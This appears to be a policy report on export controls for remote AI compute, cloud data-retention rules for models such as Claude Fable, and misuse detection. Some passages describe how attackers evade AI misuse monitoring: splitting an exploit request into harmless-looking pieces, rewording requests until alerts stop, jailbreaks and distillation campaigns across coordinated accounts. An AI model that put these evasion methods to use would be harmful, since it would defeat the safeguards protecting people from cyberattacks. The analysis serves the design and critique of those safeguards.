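American export law developed around things that cross borders, but a chip in a Japanese data centre doesn't move when a company in Shanghai rents it. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its regulations didn't cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies could therefore legally rent chips that they were barred from buying.

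The bureau treated hosted software separately. If a company ran a program on an American server and let foreigners use it over the internet, no export took place, as long as those users could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A managed model service fits that description well, because customers never receive the weights.

A law can thus close the gap for customers who rent chips and leave it open for those who use hosted models. The two kinds of access also carry different risks. A customer who rents chips can train a new model or run one with its safeguards removed. A hosted model comes with the developer's safeguards, but it immediately gives the customer capabilities that might have cost billions to train.

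### From a proposal to a binding rule

Egan and Heim designed their scheme for the first gap. Compute providers would collect information about customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report to the government any customer matching an official "high-risk" profile. The government could require them to refuse particular companies. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme with industry's help, and the United States would press other countries to adopt similar rules. The scheme covers the development of models and leaves inference for later work, according to a footnote, so it would not apply to someone who only sends prompts.

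In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement for American companies that rent out infrastructure and foreign resellers of their services. They would have had to identify foreign customers and their ultimate owners, and report any foreign customers training large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose, which probably excludes an account that can only send prompts to a model chosen by the provider. It never took effect, and in 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* was still urging Congress or the department to put it into force.

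The Remote Access Security Act would instead give the Bureau of Industry and Security clear authority over remote access and leave the detailed duties to later regulations. Tan explains that cloud companies would then have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence, and that the bureau could punish companies that failed to do so, inside or outside the United States. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. In January 2026 the House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*).

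The Senate's own version, S. 3519, was still in committee in mid-2026, and it differs on the point that matters most for managed model services. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares the two using standard names for three levels of cloud service:

- Infrastructure as a service means rented machines, such as bare-metal servers.
- Platform as a service adds managed tools with which a customer can build or train something.
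- Software as a service is a finished program used over the internet, and the brief puts access to a hosted model here.

The Senate text covers only infrastructure, so a Chinese company could not rent restricted chips directly but could still train a model on a managed platform that used them. IAPS recommends covering platforms too. The House text defines remote access so broadly that it appears to include software, which would give the bureau authority over who may use American models. IAPS doesn't object in principle but wants Congress to set careful limits, because the same definition could cover much ordinary business software.

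The government has already restricted two models without such a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both. IAPS notes that the letter relied on controls meant for military-intelligence users. The letter referred to sending or taking the model out of the United States "in any manner", and IAPS finds it unclear whether those words, or existing law, cover a person who only uses the model remotely.

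### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The Commerce Department has acted on rented chips without waiting for the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre when the sender has "knowledge" that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. In export law, knowledge includes deliberately ignoring warning signs. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from those places.

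A significant amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. One chip's figure is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, comes to about 15,800. Dividing 12 million by that gives about 760 H100s, or around 300 of the newer B200s if each is worth two and a half H100s, the ratio ChinaTalk uses. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that trained models on some 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, had roughly seven times the permitted amount. (The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.)

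Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the bureau tries to prevent evasion. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot split a large Chinese customer among connected sites. The duty also arises when a data centre changes its use after the chips arrive, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

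The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see, because it decided that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption makes the intended-use check much more important, since ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, runs very large recommender systems and also trains language models.

If the Singapore company rents 400 B200s in Japan through its reseller, the data centre needs a licence. If the company rents only 200, the data centre doesn't need one, provided it has no other customers with parents in the listed countries. The same applies if the company rents 200 at each of two unconnected sites. The Shanghai parent could then still use 400 chips in total, though splitting them would make it harder to train one model on all of them.

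The rule also does not cover chips sold to data centres inside the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering data centres anywhere, and the rule's text does say "wherever located". But the duty applies only to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, and selling a chip to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. If the Singapore company rented its 400 chips there, the rule would not apply. Tan had warned in May that blocking only rentals abroad would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States.

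Model access is mostly outside the rule too. The bureau describes the danger as computing power used for "training or running" advanced models, so it goes further than Egan and Heim by including inference on rented chips. However, it controls only the supply of chips to data centres. Wiley Rein thinks the rule narrows the bureau's old position on remote use but does not entirely reverse it. A Chinese-owned company that sent a huge volume of prompts to a model hosted abroad might conceivably count as receiving computing power "indirectly", but an ordinary customer of a managed model service would not come near the threshold. The rule also abolished the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and nobody had enforced.

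| Measure | Status | What it asks of providers | Rented chips | Use of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Proposal, 2023 | Identify large customers, keep records, report high-risk ones | Yes, above a threshold | No |
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Never in force | Identify foreign customers and their owners; report some training | Yes | Probably not |
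| Remote Access Security Act, House text | Passed by the House, January 2026 | Nothing until the bureau writes regulations | Yes | Apparently |
| Remote Access Security Act, Senate text | In committee in mid-2026 | Nothing until the bureau writes regulations | Yes, but not managed training platforms | No |
| November 2026 rule | In force | Investigate ownership; get a licence above the threshold | Only outside the United States | Not for ordinary use |

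The cloud provider therefore has no general duty under these measures to find out about the Singapore company's connection to Shanghai when it sells the company Claude or GPT-6 Astra through the Japanese reseller. The provider may still have promised the developer that it would check, and its own terms may let it refuse the sale.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how large the first gap is. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that Chinese companies could use rented chips equal to about 1.03 million H100s, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The conversion divides each chip's top speed at low numerical precision by that of an H100 and ignores memory and software. ChinaTalk assigned a range of sizes to each known or reported cluster, added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, and repeatedly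 sampled from those ranges in a simulation. The multiplier is essentially a guess, and the biggest variable among the known sites was a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gave a far wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King calculated the upper figure by starting with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left about 16 million, and then the compute that American frontier developers use, which left 11 million. A closer look at the smaller buyers reduced that to 9 million. The upper figure includes everything Chinese companies could in principle have rented, and King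 thinks the true number is probably near the bottom of the range.

Even the low figure, 670,000, is large compared with what China owns. IAPS says it would raise the country's access to advanced computing by about 60%. ChinaTalk's estimate implies nearly the same proportion, 56%, but only because ChinaTalk also counts more chips inside China, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The two estimates therefore support each other less than the similar percentages suggest.

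Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The chips have to exchange data quickly with one another, but they can do so within one building in Malaysia while the engineers work in Beijing. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them.

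Chinese customers have found both large and small suppliers. ByteDance has worked with Oracle and, according to ChinaTalk, also has an arrangement through Aolani Cloud, a much smaller company. According to Tan, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, and at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. He stresses that these rentals were legal. ChinaTalk had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for capacity but could not find out how many neoclouds had agreed.

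Only a small part of China's remote access seems to be rented inside the United States. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, cites a December report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that puts it at about 13%. ByteDance accounts for most of that. The report estimates that by the end of the year the company will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud providers, though the number could be from 10,000 to 200,000. The central estimate is about 200 times the threshold that applies abroad. Some of those chips may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance keeps a 19.9% share, rather than train Chinese models. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere because American intelligence agencies can collect information more easily inside the United States.

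The cloud companies could narrow these ranges from their own billing records, at least for customers whose parent companies they have traced. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what share of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

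## What is recorded, for how long and who may read it

A customer that passes every identity check can still send harmful prompts. The provider's retention rules determine whether anyone can read those prompts a week later. These rules differ between models within a single cloud service, and on Amazon Bedrock they changed several times in 2026.

### What a provider can keep

Under zero data retention, the provider discards prompts and outputs once it has returned the answer. A classifier can still examine each request on arrival and block it, and the provider can keep the classifier's labels without the text. The provider might know that the engineer with the mail server had sent forty requests that looked like attempts at an exploit, but nobody could read them to learn whether the server belonged to the engineer's employer. Honest customers are safest under this rule because the text is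 gone before a thief, court or curious employee can obtain it from the provider's records.

A provider can instead store only the traffic that a classifier flags. It then keeps the forty requests for later review but not the hotel brochures. However, it can't later review anything the classifier missed. If the engineer splits the job into pieces that each look like routine programming, the classifier may flag none of them, and the provider will have no record of them.

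Storing everything preserves those pieces, so the provider can connect them later. After learning of a new kind of attack, the provider can also run a better classifier over old traffic. But the archive then holds weeks of every customer's confidential text, nearly all of it innocent. The usual limit is 30 days, so if someone spreads a project evenly over three months, only about a third of it is on file at any time.

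Who holds the records matters about as much as how much is recorded. The developer, the cloud company or the customer can store them, and whoever controls the encryption keys decides who can read them. The provider may let its staff read flagged text or have software assess it instead. A person is often better at telling a security test from a real attack, but legal and financial rules restrict who may see some material, such as a client's letters to a lawyer or a bank's unpublished results.

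### How the rules on Bedrock changed

In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that AWS did not store prompts or outputs or pass them to model developers, and that its checks were fully automated, with no human review. AWS looked for repeated violations in labels produced by automated classifiers, and reserved the right to share anonymised figures with model developers. If it suspected misuse, it emailed the customer to ask for an explanation.

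AWS changed its service terms on 1 June. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, compared the old and new wording. The new terms let Bedrock store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, solely to detect violations. They also no longer describe the abuse checks as "automated".

The reason became clear eight days later, when Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 were released. AWS said customers had to turn on a setting, provider_data_share, before using either model. Anthropic required all traffic to be stored for 30 days, and required human review, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. AWS warned that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Customers who kept the zero-retention setting could still use older models, but Bedrock would reject their requests to the new ones.

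AWS and Anthropic gave different accounts of where the text went. The mid-June version of AWS's *Data retention* stated that Bedrock shared prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* stated that Bedrock customers' retained data stayed in AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, pointed out that both could be true if Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read the copies where AWS stored them. He complained that neither company had given a direct answer in writing.

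Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June, and Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock with the same condition. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) reported on 5 July that calls still required provider_data_share. The condition had gone by 1 September, when AWS launched Fable 5.1 with a different setting, aws_review. Under this setting, Amazon's own staff do the human review and the text stays inside AWS.

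As it stood on 23 November, AWS's *Data retention* required aws_review for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. AWS keeps these models' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, may review them and does not share them with Anthropic. The European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gave the same rule in November for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 but, unlike the main documentation, did not mention Fable 5.2.

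The two AWS pages differ on how much AWS staff may read. The European page limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, while the main page allows review "on any request", so a cautious customer would assume the broader permission. AWS also promises to store text for at most 30 days, while Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models whose capabilities trigger these rules, requires at least 30. AWS can meet both terms only by deleting the text on exactly the thirtieth day.

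Customers who switched on provider_data_share in the summer can leave it on, since it still satisfies the requirement. AWS now calls it a legacy setting and says that AWS does not share content with developers "today". A customer who leaves it on has therefore agreed in advance to sharing if AWS resumes it. The setting applies to one AWS region at a time, and if Bedrock sends a request to another region for processing, the stored copy stays in that other region.

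The change replaced one set of reviewers with another. Anthropic's staff presumably know the model's weaknesses better and can compare an attack with what they see on their other sales channels. Amazon's staff can look at the rest of the customer's account, but it is hard to tell from outside whether they have comparable experience of AI misuse, since AWS had told customers only months earlier that no human reviewed anything.

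### How customers reacted

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that Bedrock's promise that model developers never saw customers' text had helped it pass many companies' legal and security reviews. Farris argued that this neutrality was the product's whole value, and that without it Bedrock offered Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

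Anthropic became a sub-processor, another company that handles data on behalf of the customer's supplier. Regulated customers might therefore have to amend data-protection contracts, update their lists of sub-processors and reconsider the legal basis for each use. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ called the requirement a "deal breaker" and guessed that many German and other European companies would feel the same. Another, who worked with health records, had the contract with AWS that American privacy law requires, but did not have one with Anthropic.

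Farris also worried that Anthropic, as an American company, would have to hand over data under the CLOUD Act, a US law that covers data American companies hold abroad. This objection is weaker than the others because AWS is also American and its customers had already accepted that risk, although giving a second company access does let the authorities request data from either one.

Much of the anger was about the launch itself. According to Securosis, AWS released the sharing setting with the models and didn't warn security teams. Anyone with a suitable key could change the setting for a whole account with one command. The system also logged that change under a different name from ordinary Bedrock activity, so existing security tools were likely to miss it. AWS had designed a policy that let an organisation forbid every setting except zero retention, but it didn't publish the instructions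 until after the launch. Farris criticised AWS for promoting the sharing setting but not this safeguard.

The switch to AWS review addressed the complaint about Anthropic's access, but it didn't help customers whose rules forbid any outsider from reading the text, because Amazon employees are outsiders too.

### Other models and other clouds

AWS applies a lighter rule to OpenAI's models. It keeps only the traffic its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, and describes the later analysis as automated. Eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt. AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) announced the general release of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on Bedrock in June. AWS (2026) also announced that Claude Opus 5, a less capable model than Fable, came to Bedrock with zero retention by default.

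These differences make it harder for AWS to connect one customer's requests to several developers' models. If the engineer asks Fable 5.2 for an exploit, tries again with GPT-6 Astra and finishes with gpt-oss, AWS stores the first attempt, stores the second only if a classifier flags it, and keeps no text from the third. AWS may still have labels for all three, but no investigator could read the full text of every attempt.

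Unless it has an exemption, a company that buys directly from OpenAI leaves a fuller record than one that uses Bedrock. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and outputs, for all use of its API for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can have their text left out of the logs, but they then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules.

Microsoft has employees review flagged text from the OpenAI models it runs only as a last resort. According to Microsoft's July 2025 description, flagged text may first go to another AI model for a second check, and the abuse-monitoring system does not store the text it sends for that check. If the second model's confidence is too low, an authorised employee may read the text on a secured workstation after a manager approves the request. For customers whose service runs in the European Economic Area, the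 employee must also be located there. Customers with very sensitive data can apply for an exemption from human review, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. The description gives no storage period and refers readers to a separate privacy page.

Anthropic's retention requirement for Claude applies across clouds. Anthropic tells customers of Google's Agent Platform that they must enable retention to use Fable and that the stored data stays in Google Cloud. It says only a small set of approved reviewers can read flagged text, but doesn't specify whether Google or Anthropic employs them in this case. In Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic runs Claude itself, a customer with zero retention has to open a separate Azure subscription to use models that require retention.

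The duty to report child sexual abuse images applies whatever terms the customer has arranged. OpenAI keeps suspected images for manual review even for customers with zero retention, and AWS reserves the right to do something similar on Bedrock.

| Model and route | What the provider stores | How long | Who holds it | Who may read it | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock | All traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS | AWS staff | Temporary zero retention for eligible customers |
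| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS | Automated systems | Zero retention on request, if eligible |
| Claude Opus 5 on Bedrock | Nothing by default | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable on Google's Agent Platform | All traffic | 30 days | Google Cloud | Approved reviewers, after a flag | Temporary zero retention for eligible customers |
| Claude Fable run by Anthropic (direct, Claude Platform on AWS, Foundry) | All traffic | 30 days | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers, after a flag | Temporary zero retention for eligible customers |
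| OpenAI models run by Microsoft (July 2025 rules) | Text that may need human review | Set out separately | Microsoft | Authorised Microsoft staff, if automated review is inconclusive | No human review for approved customers |
| OpenAI models direct from OpenAI | Logs of all API use | Up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI | Zero retention or text-free logs for approved customers |

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

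Anthropic responded to the customers it had alienated by leaving the required copy with them. It announced the scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September after working with more than 100 companies. One group it consulted was an association whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains how the scheme is meant to work.

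A customer that qualifies sets aside storage in its own account at AWS, Microsoft or Google for its record of prompts and outputs. It can encrypt the record with its own keys, decide which employees have access and log every time someone opens it. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattack or biological capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login details. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it alerts the customer, whose staff read the conversations and decide what to do, so no Anthropic employee needs to see them.

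Suppose the engineer works for a bank and spends ten days asking Fable 5.2 about different parts of the mail server. No single question looks alarming, but the software connects them and alerts the bank's security team. The team can look up in minutes whether the bank owns the server and whether anyone ordered a test. A reviewer at Amazon or Anthropic would have to guess or ask the bank.

Customers can separately choose to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for the scheme, but the cloud company charges for the storage and for moving data out of it. The charge for moving data suggests that Anthropic's software may analyse the traffic outside the customer's account, although one customer Anthropic quotes was satisfied that the logs "don't go anywhere else unless we want them to".

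Anthropic describes the result as combining the privacy of zero retention with the ability to detect misuse. That description is generous about privacy because moving a compulsory copy is different from abolishing it, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* when the plan leaked in August. A court could order a bank to produce 30 days of prompts from its own storage, and a hacker could steal them from there. heise online's *Für Unternehmen* (2026) described the arrangement as zero retention in return for customers policing misuse themselves, while The Stack put more emphasis on Anthropic's systems still doing the monitoring. Both are partly right, since Anthropic runs the detection and the customer makes the judgement.

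The scheme reached public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Two days before that report, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. But access was still limited. Submitting Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, does not guarantee access, and on 24 November Anthropic was still describing a phased rollout.

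On Bedrock, the scheme has mostly been a temporary exemption. In November, the European edition of AWS's page still listed customer-held storage and keys as planned. In the meantime, AWS keeps none of eligible customers' traffic on the Fable models until 31 December 2026, after which it will again keep all of it for up to 30 days.

For about four months, some customers with especially sensitive work have been able to use Anthropic's most capable general model with no stored record. Anthropic had introduced the 30-day retention rule because checks on single requests miss some attacks. To limit the risk, it restricts the exemption to customers' internal applications, which keeps out the general public. It also still screens every request as it arrives and can withdraw the exemption after misuse. However, it lets some products built on Claude offer zero retention to their own business customers,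 on terms it negotiates. Anthropic may then know little about the end user and have no text to examine.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier, on 19 August. It looks for patterns across related requests, whereas OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers examined each request by itself. The text it uses stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's 30-day rule, which was still keeping some business customers away from Fable at the time.

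The main difference from Anthropic's scheme is who receives information about an alert. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to show OpenAI the conversations. Anthropic's announcement describes alerts that go directly to the customer and mentions no equivalent signal for Anthropic.

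The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT accounts, which never had zero retention. By November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed the system as an available control in two forms. In the first, the customer provides the storage. In the second, which OpenAI used to call Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and bars its staff from reading them unless the law requires it. OpenAI reserves the right to impose this second form on particular zero-retention customers for particular models, with written notice. OpenAI's promise of zero retention is therefore conditional, much as AWS's was in June.

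None of this automatically applies to OpenAI's models on Bedrock. For example, OpenAI says Amazon processes all customer data when a company runs the coding agent Codex through Bedrock, so AWS's rule on flagged traffic applies.

### Customer-held keys and sealed hardware

Both schemes rely partly on encryption keys that the customer controls. Anthropic says the customer creates the key in its cloud provider's key-management service. Anthropic can use the key only through that service, which records each operation in a log the customer can inspect. A bank, for example, could see when Anthropic's software had opened its records and presumably withdraw permission.

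A customer-controlled encryption key restricts access to stored copies, but a program with permission to use the key can still read the text. If the customer withdraws that permission, the monitoring stops and no one else can read the stored text, even an investigator with a good reason to.

A stored key also doesn't protect a prompt while the model is reading it. Models can't ordinarily work on encrypted text, so the server has to decrypt the prompt in memory, where an administrator with enough access could read it. Confidential computing prevents this by using special processors that encrypt what they write to memory with a key that never leaves the chip. An administrator who inspects the memory sees only encrypted data. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software can request an attestation from the chip, which is a signed fingerprint of the program the chip is running. If the fingerprint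 doesn't match a version the customer trusts, the software doesn't send the prompt.

The hardware protection that Amazon advertises for GPT-5.6 on Bedrock appears to be of this kind, but a sealed chip doesn't stop the program inside it from sending a copy of a prompt elsewhere. AWS describes Bedrock as a service with zero operator access, "subject to" its rules on abuse detection. A flagged prompt to GPT-5.6 can therefore be stored for up to 30 days even if no operator could have read it on the chip. To know what leaves the sealed system, a customer has to know what the program does, and an attestation helps only if someone trustworthy has examined that program.

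A classifier inside the sealed system could make monitoring less intrusive by releasing only a label such as "cyberattack, severe". But the provider's staff could not check the label unless the customer let them read the text, so they would either act on some false alarms or ignore some real attacks.

### When the customer may be the misuser

Customer review works well when the customer is the victim. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved login details stolen from business customers, and a company has a strong reason to respond when a thief is using its account. Review also usually works when the misuse comes from a rogue employee, because someone at the company knows what the employee's job is and can ask about the activity.

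Leaving the alerts and records with the company that uses the model works badly when the company itself wants an exploit. Suppose the company is a front for a criminal group. The group can see from the alerts which requests the software noticed, and keep rewording them until the alerts stop. It also controls the storage, so it might delete or alter the record. A firm that sells intrusion tools could mark every alert as authorised work, and a bank that finds a crime by its own staff may prefer to deal with it quietly.

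Choosing customers carefully reduces this danger. A large bank under constant supervision is unlikely to be a front company, and most of the organisations Anthropic consulted are of that kind. The danger grows as the scheme becomes broadly available, because more customers will be companies that nobody has examined closely. Tracing a customer's owners then matters more than it did when an outside reviewer could read the text.

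Separate storage may also make it harder to detect one campaign that spans several customers. If attackers steal logins at five companies and send a fifth of their requests through each, every company holds a fifth of the evidence under its own keys. Anthropic's software could in principle compare the five. Anthropic says detection has to connect activity across accounts, but doesn't say whether that includes accounts belonging to different customers. AWS could make the comparison on Bedrock under the ordinary Fable rule, since it holds everyone's traffic itself.

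OpenAI's design deals better with a dishonest customer, because the customer can't stop the signal from reaching OpenAI. OpenAI then has to judge the account from a category and a severity rating. An innocent customer can clear its name by showing the conversations. A guilty customer will refuse, but a law firm protecting its clients might too, so OpenAI can't treat refusal as proof of guilt.

Under a further power called Safety Retention, OpenAI can end zero retention for a particular customer's use of a model if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. Its staff can then read whatever the classifiers flag. OpenAI says it will notify the customer in writing beforehand. Honest companies would want that notice, but it would also give a criminal customer time to move its work to another supplier before the recording began.

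## Detecting misuse in the records

Software does nearly all of the searching through the month of stored traffic, and employees do the small remainder. The provider then often asks the customer whether suspicious activity was legitimate.

### From the first flag to the customer's reply

Classifiers check each request as it arrives. AWS has described classifiers on Bedrock that label prompts and outputs with a type of harm and a level of confidence. These checks need computing power of their own, which costs money. This was a problem for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which look for harmful exchanges and for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A version that read the prompt and the output together cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers, but it increased computing by 50%. Anthropic then added a first classifier that uses less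 computing. It screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the more demanding classifier. The first classifier can be oversensitive without annoying customers, because its flags lead to a closer check and not to a refusal.

A request may pass through filters from two companies. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter that Google applies to Claude requests to detect child sexual abuse images, separate from the filters Anthropic ships with its models. Such filters classify content but can't identify its purpose. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* explains that a model may refuse to help users such as police analysts reading threats and health workers processing notes from a crisis.

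Microsoft then scores a customer's pattern of use over time by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. An engineer who asks once for code to exploit a mail server and accepts a refusal would therefore score lower than one who rewords the request forty times, even if neither gets the code.

As of August 2026, Google Cloud ran automated investigation tools over all logged traffic to the Claude Fable and Mythos models. For most other models, it logged prompts only after a classifier had found something suspicious. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement were exempt from that logging by default, so Google would have had fewer records to investigate if one of them misused Gemini.

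Software can also link sessions and accounts that share traits such as a network address, a payment card, the timing of requests or nearly identical prompts. How much it can link depends on the unit it monitors. In 2024, when Microsoft introduced a feature for finding abusive users, it said its ordinary abuse monitoring worked at the level of the Azure OpenAI resource, a customer's own instance of the service. An app with ten thousand users might run on a single resource. The new feature could rank individual users, but only if the customer attached a user identifier to each request.

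Employees see very little of this traffic. Microsoft's reviewers can retrieve only individual requests, by number, and only if the system has already flagged them or they belong to a suspicious pattern. This protects customers, but it also prevents reviewers from browsing an account on a hunch.

Finally, the provider refers the case to the customer. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* asks customers to acknowledge an abuse report within 24 hours, investigate, fix the problem and report back. The report includes a small sample of prompt identifiers, and AWS advises customers to look for patterns beyond the sample. But Bedrock's logging for customers is off by default, so a customer that never turned it on may be unable to look up the identifiers. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer gets the alerts directly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s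 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find staff to handle them.

### Misuse in harmless pieces

Anthropic began storing traffic because checks on single requests miss misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. A stricter classifier doesn't solve the problem, because each of the engineer's questions about the mail server might be one that thousands of programmers ask, and flagging every such question would flag those programmers too.

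Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the best documented example. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the approximate wording of a prompt in which distillers told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. That prompt would seem harmless coming from one customer. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

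In some cases, a person could read every exchange and find nothing dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. The student model picks up general reasoning ability, which carries over to those subjects. A classifier for biology or exploit code would miss such a campaign, but one that measures volume and repetition might catch it.

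### Ten million sessions a day

Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a day, where a session is one continuous piece of work with a model, and one session in 100,000 is malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the innocent ones. A second check then keeps 90% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones. These figures are invented for illustration.

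| Stage | Malicious sessions | Innocent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic in a day | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 50,000 |
| Left after the second check | about 86 | about 50 |

Only about one in 527 sessions that the classifier flags is malicious. The classifier wrongly flags a small share of innocent sessions, but innocent sessions are so much more common than malicious ones that false flags far outnumber true ones. After the second check, about 63% of the flagged sessions are malicious.

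If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, reviewing everything the classifier flags would take about 8,350 hours a day, or more than 1,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the flags that remain after the second check would take about 23 hours a day, or three people. A provider that skipped the second check would probably ignore most of its flags.

If the second check rereads only flagged sessions, the provider can store only those. A 30-day archive would then hold about 1.5 million sessions, of which 2,850 are malicious. It would leave out the malicious sessions that the classifier misses, about five a day or 150 a month. To have any chance of finding those later, the provider has to store all 300 million sessions.

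The second check has to be extremely accurate for this to work. The innocent sessions it has to clear are those that most resemble attacks, such as authorised security tests, and another classifier of the same type would probably make many of the same mistakes. If it let through 2% of the false flags, about 1,000 would remain alongside the 86 real ones, and the provider would need 23 reviewers a day. A second check does better if it uses different information, such as the customer's history or verified line of business. For example, checking whether the engineer's employer owns the mail server could settle in one step a case that rereading the prompts would not.

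A classifier that catches 95% of misuse sessions can still miss all ten that an attacker needs. This would almost never happen if the classifier had an independent chance of catching each session. But an attacker who finds a wording that gets through will keep using it, so the misses tend to come from the same people.

### Published accuracy figures

AWS, Google and Microsoft describe their detection systems in some detail but don't give detection or error rates, so an outsider can't redo the calculation with real figures for any of the three.

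Anthropic has published a false positive rate, but only for detecting distillation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applied to sessions, a provider with 10 million sessions a day could still wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them. Radar Digital adds that Anthropic may block a legitimate request and still charge for it.

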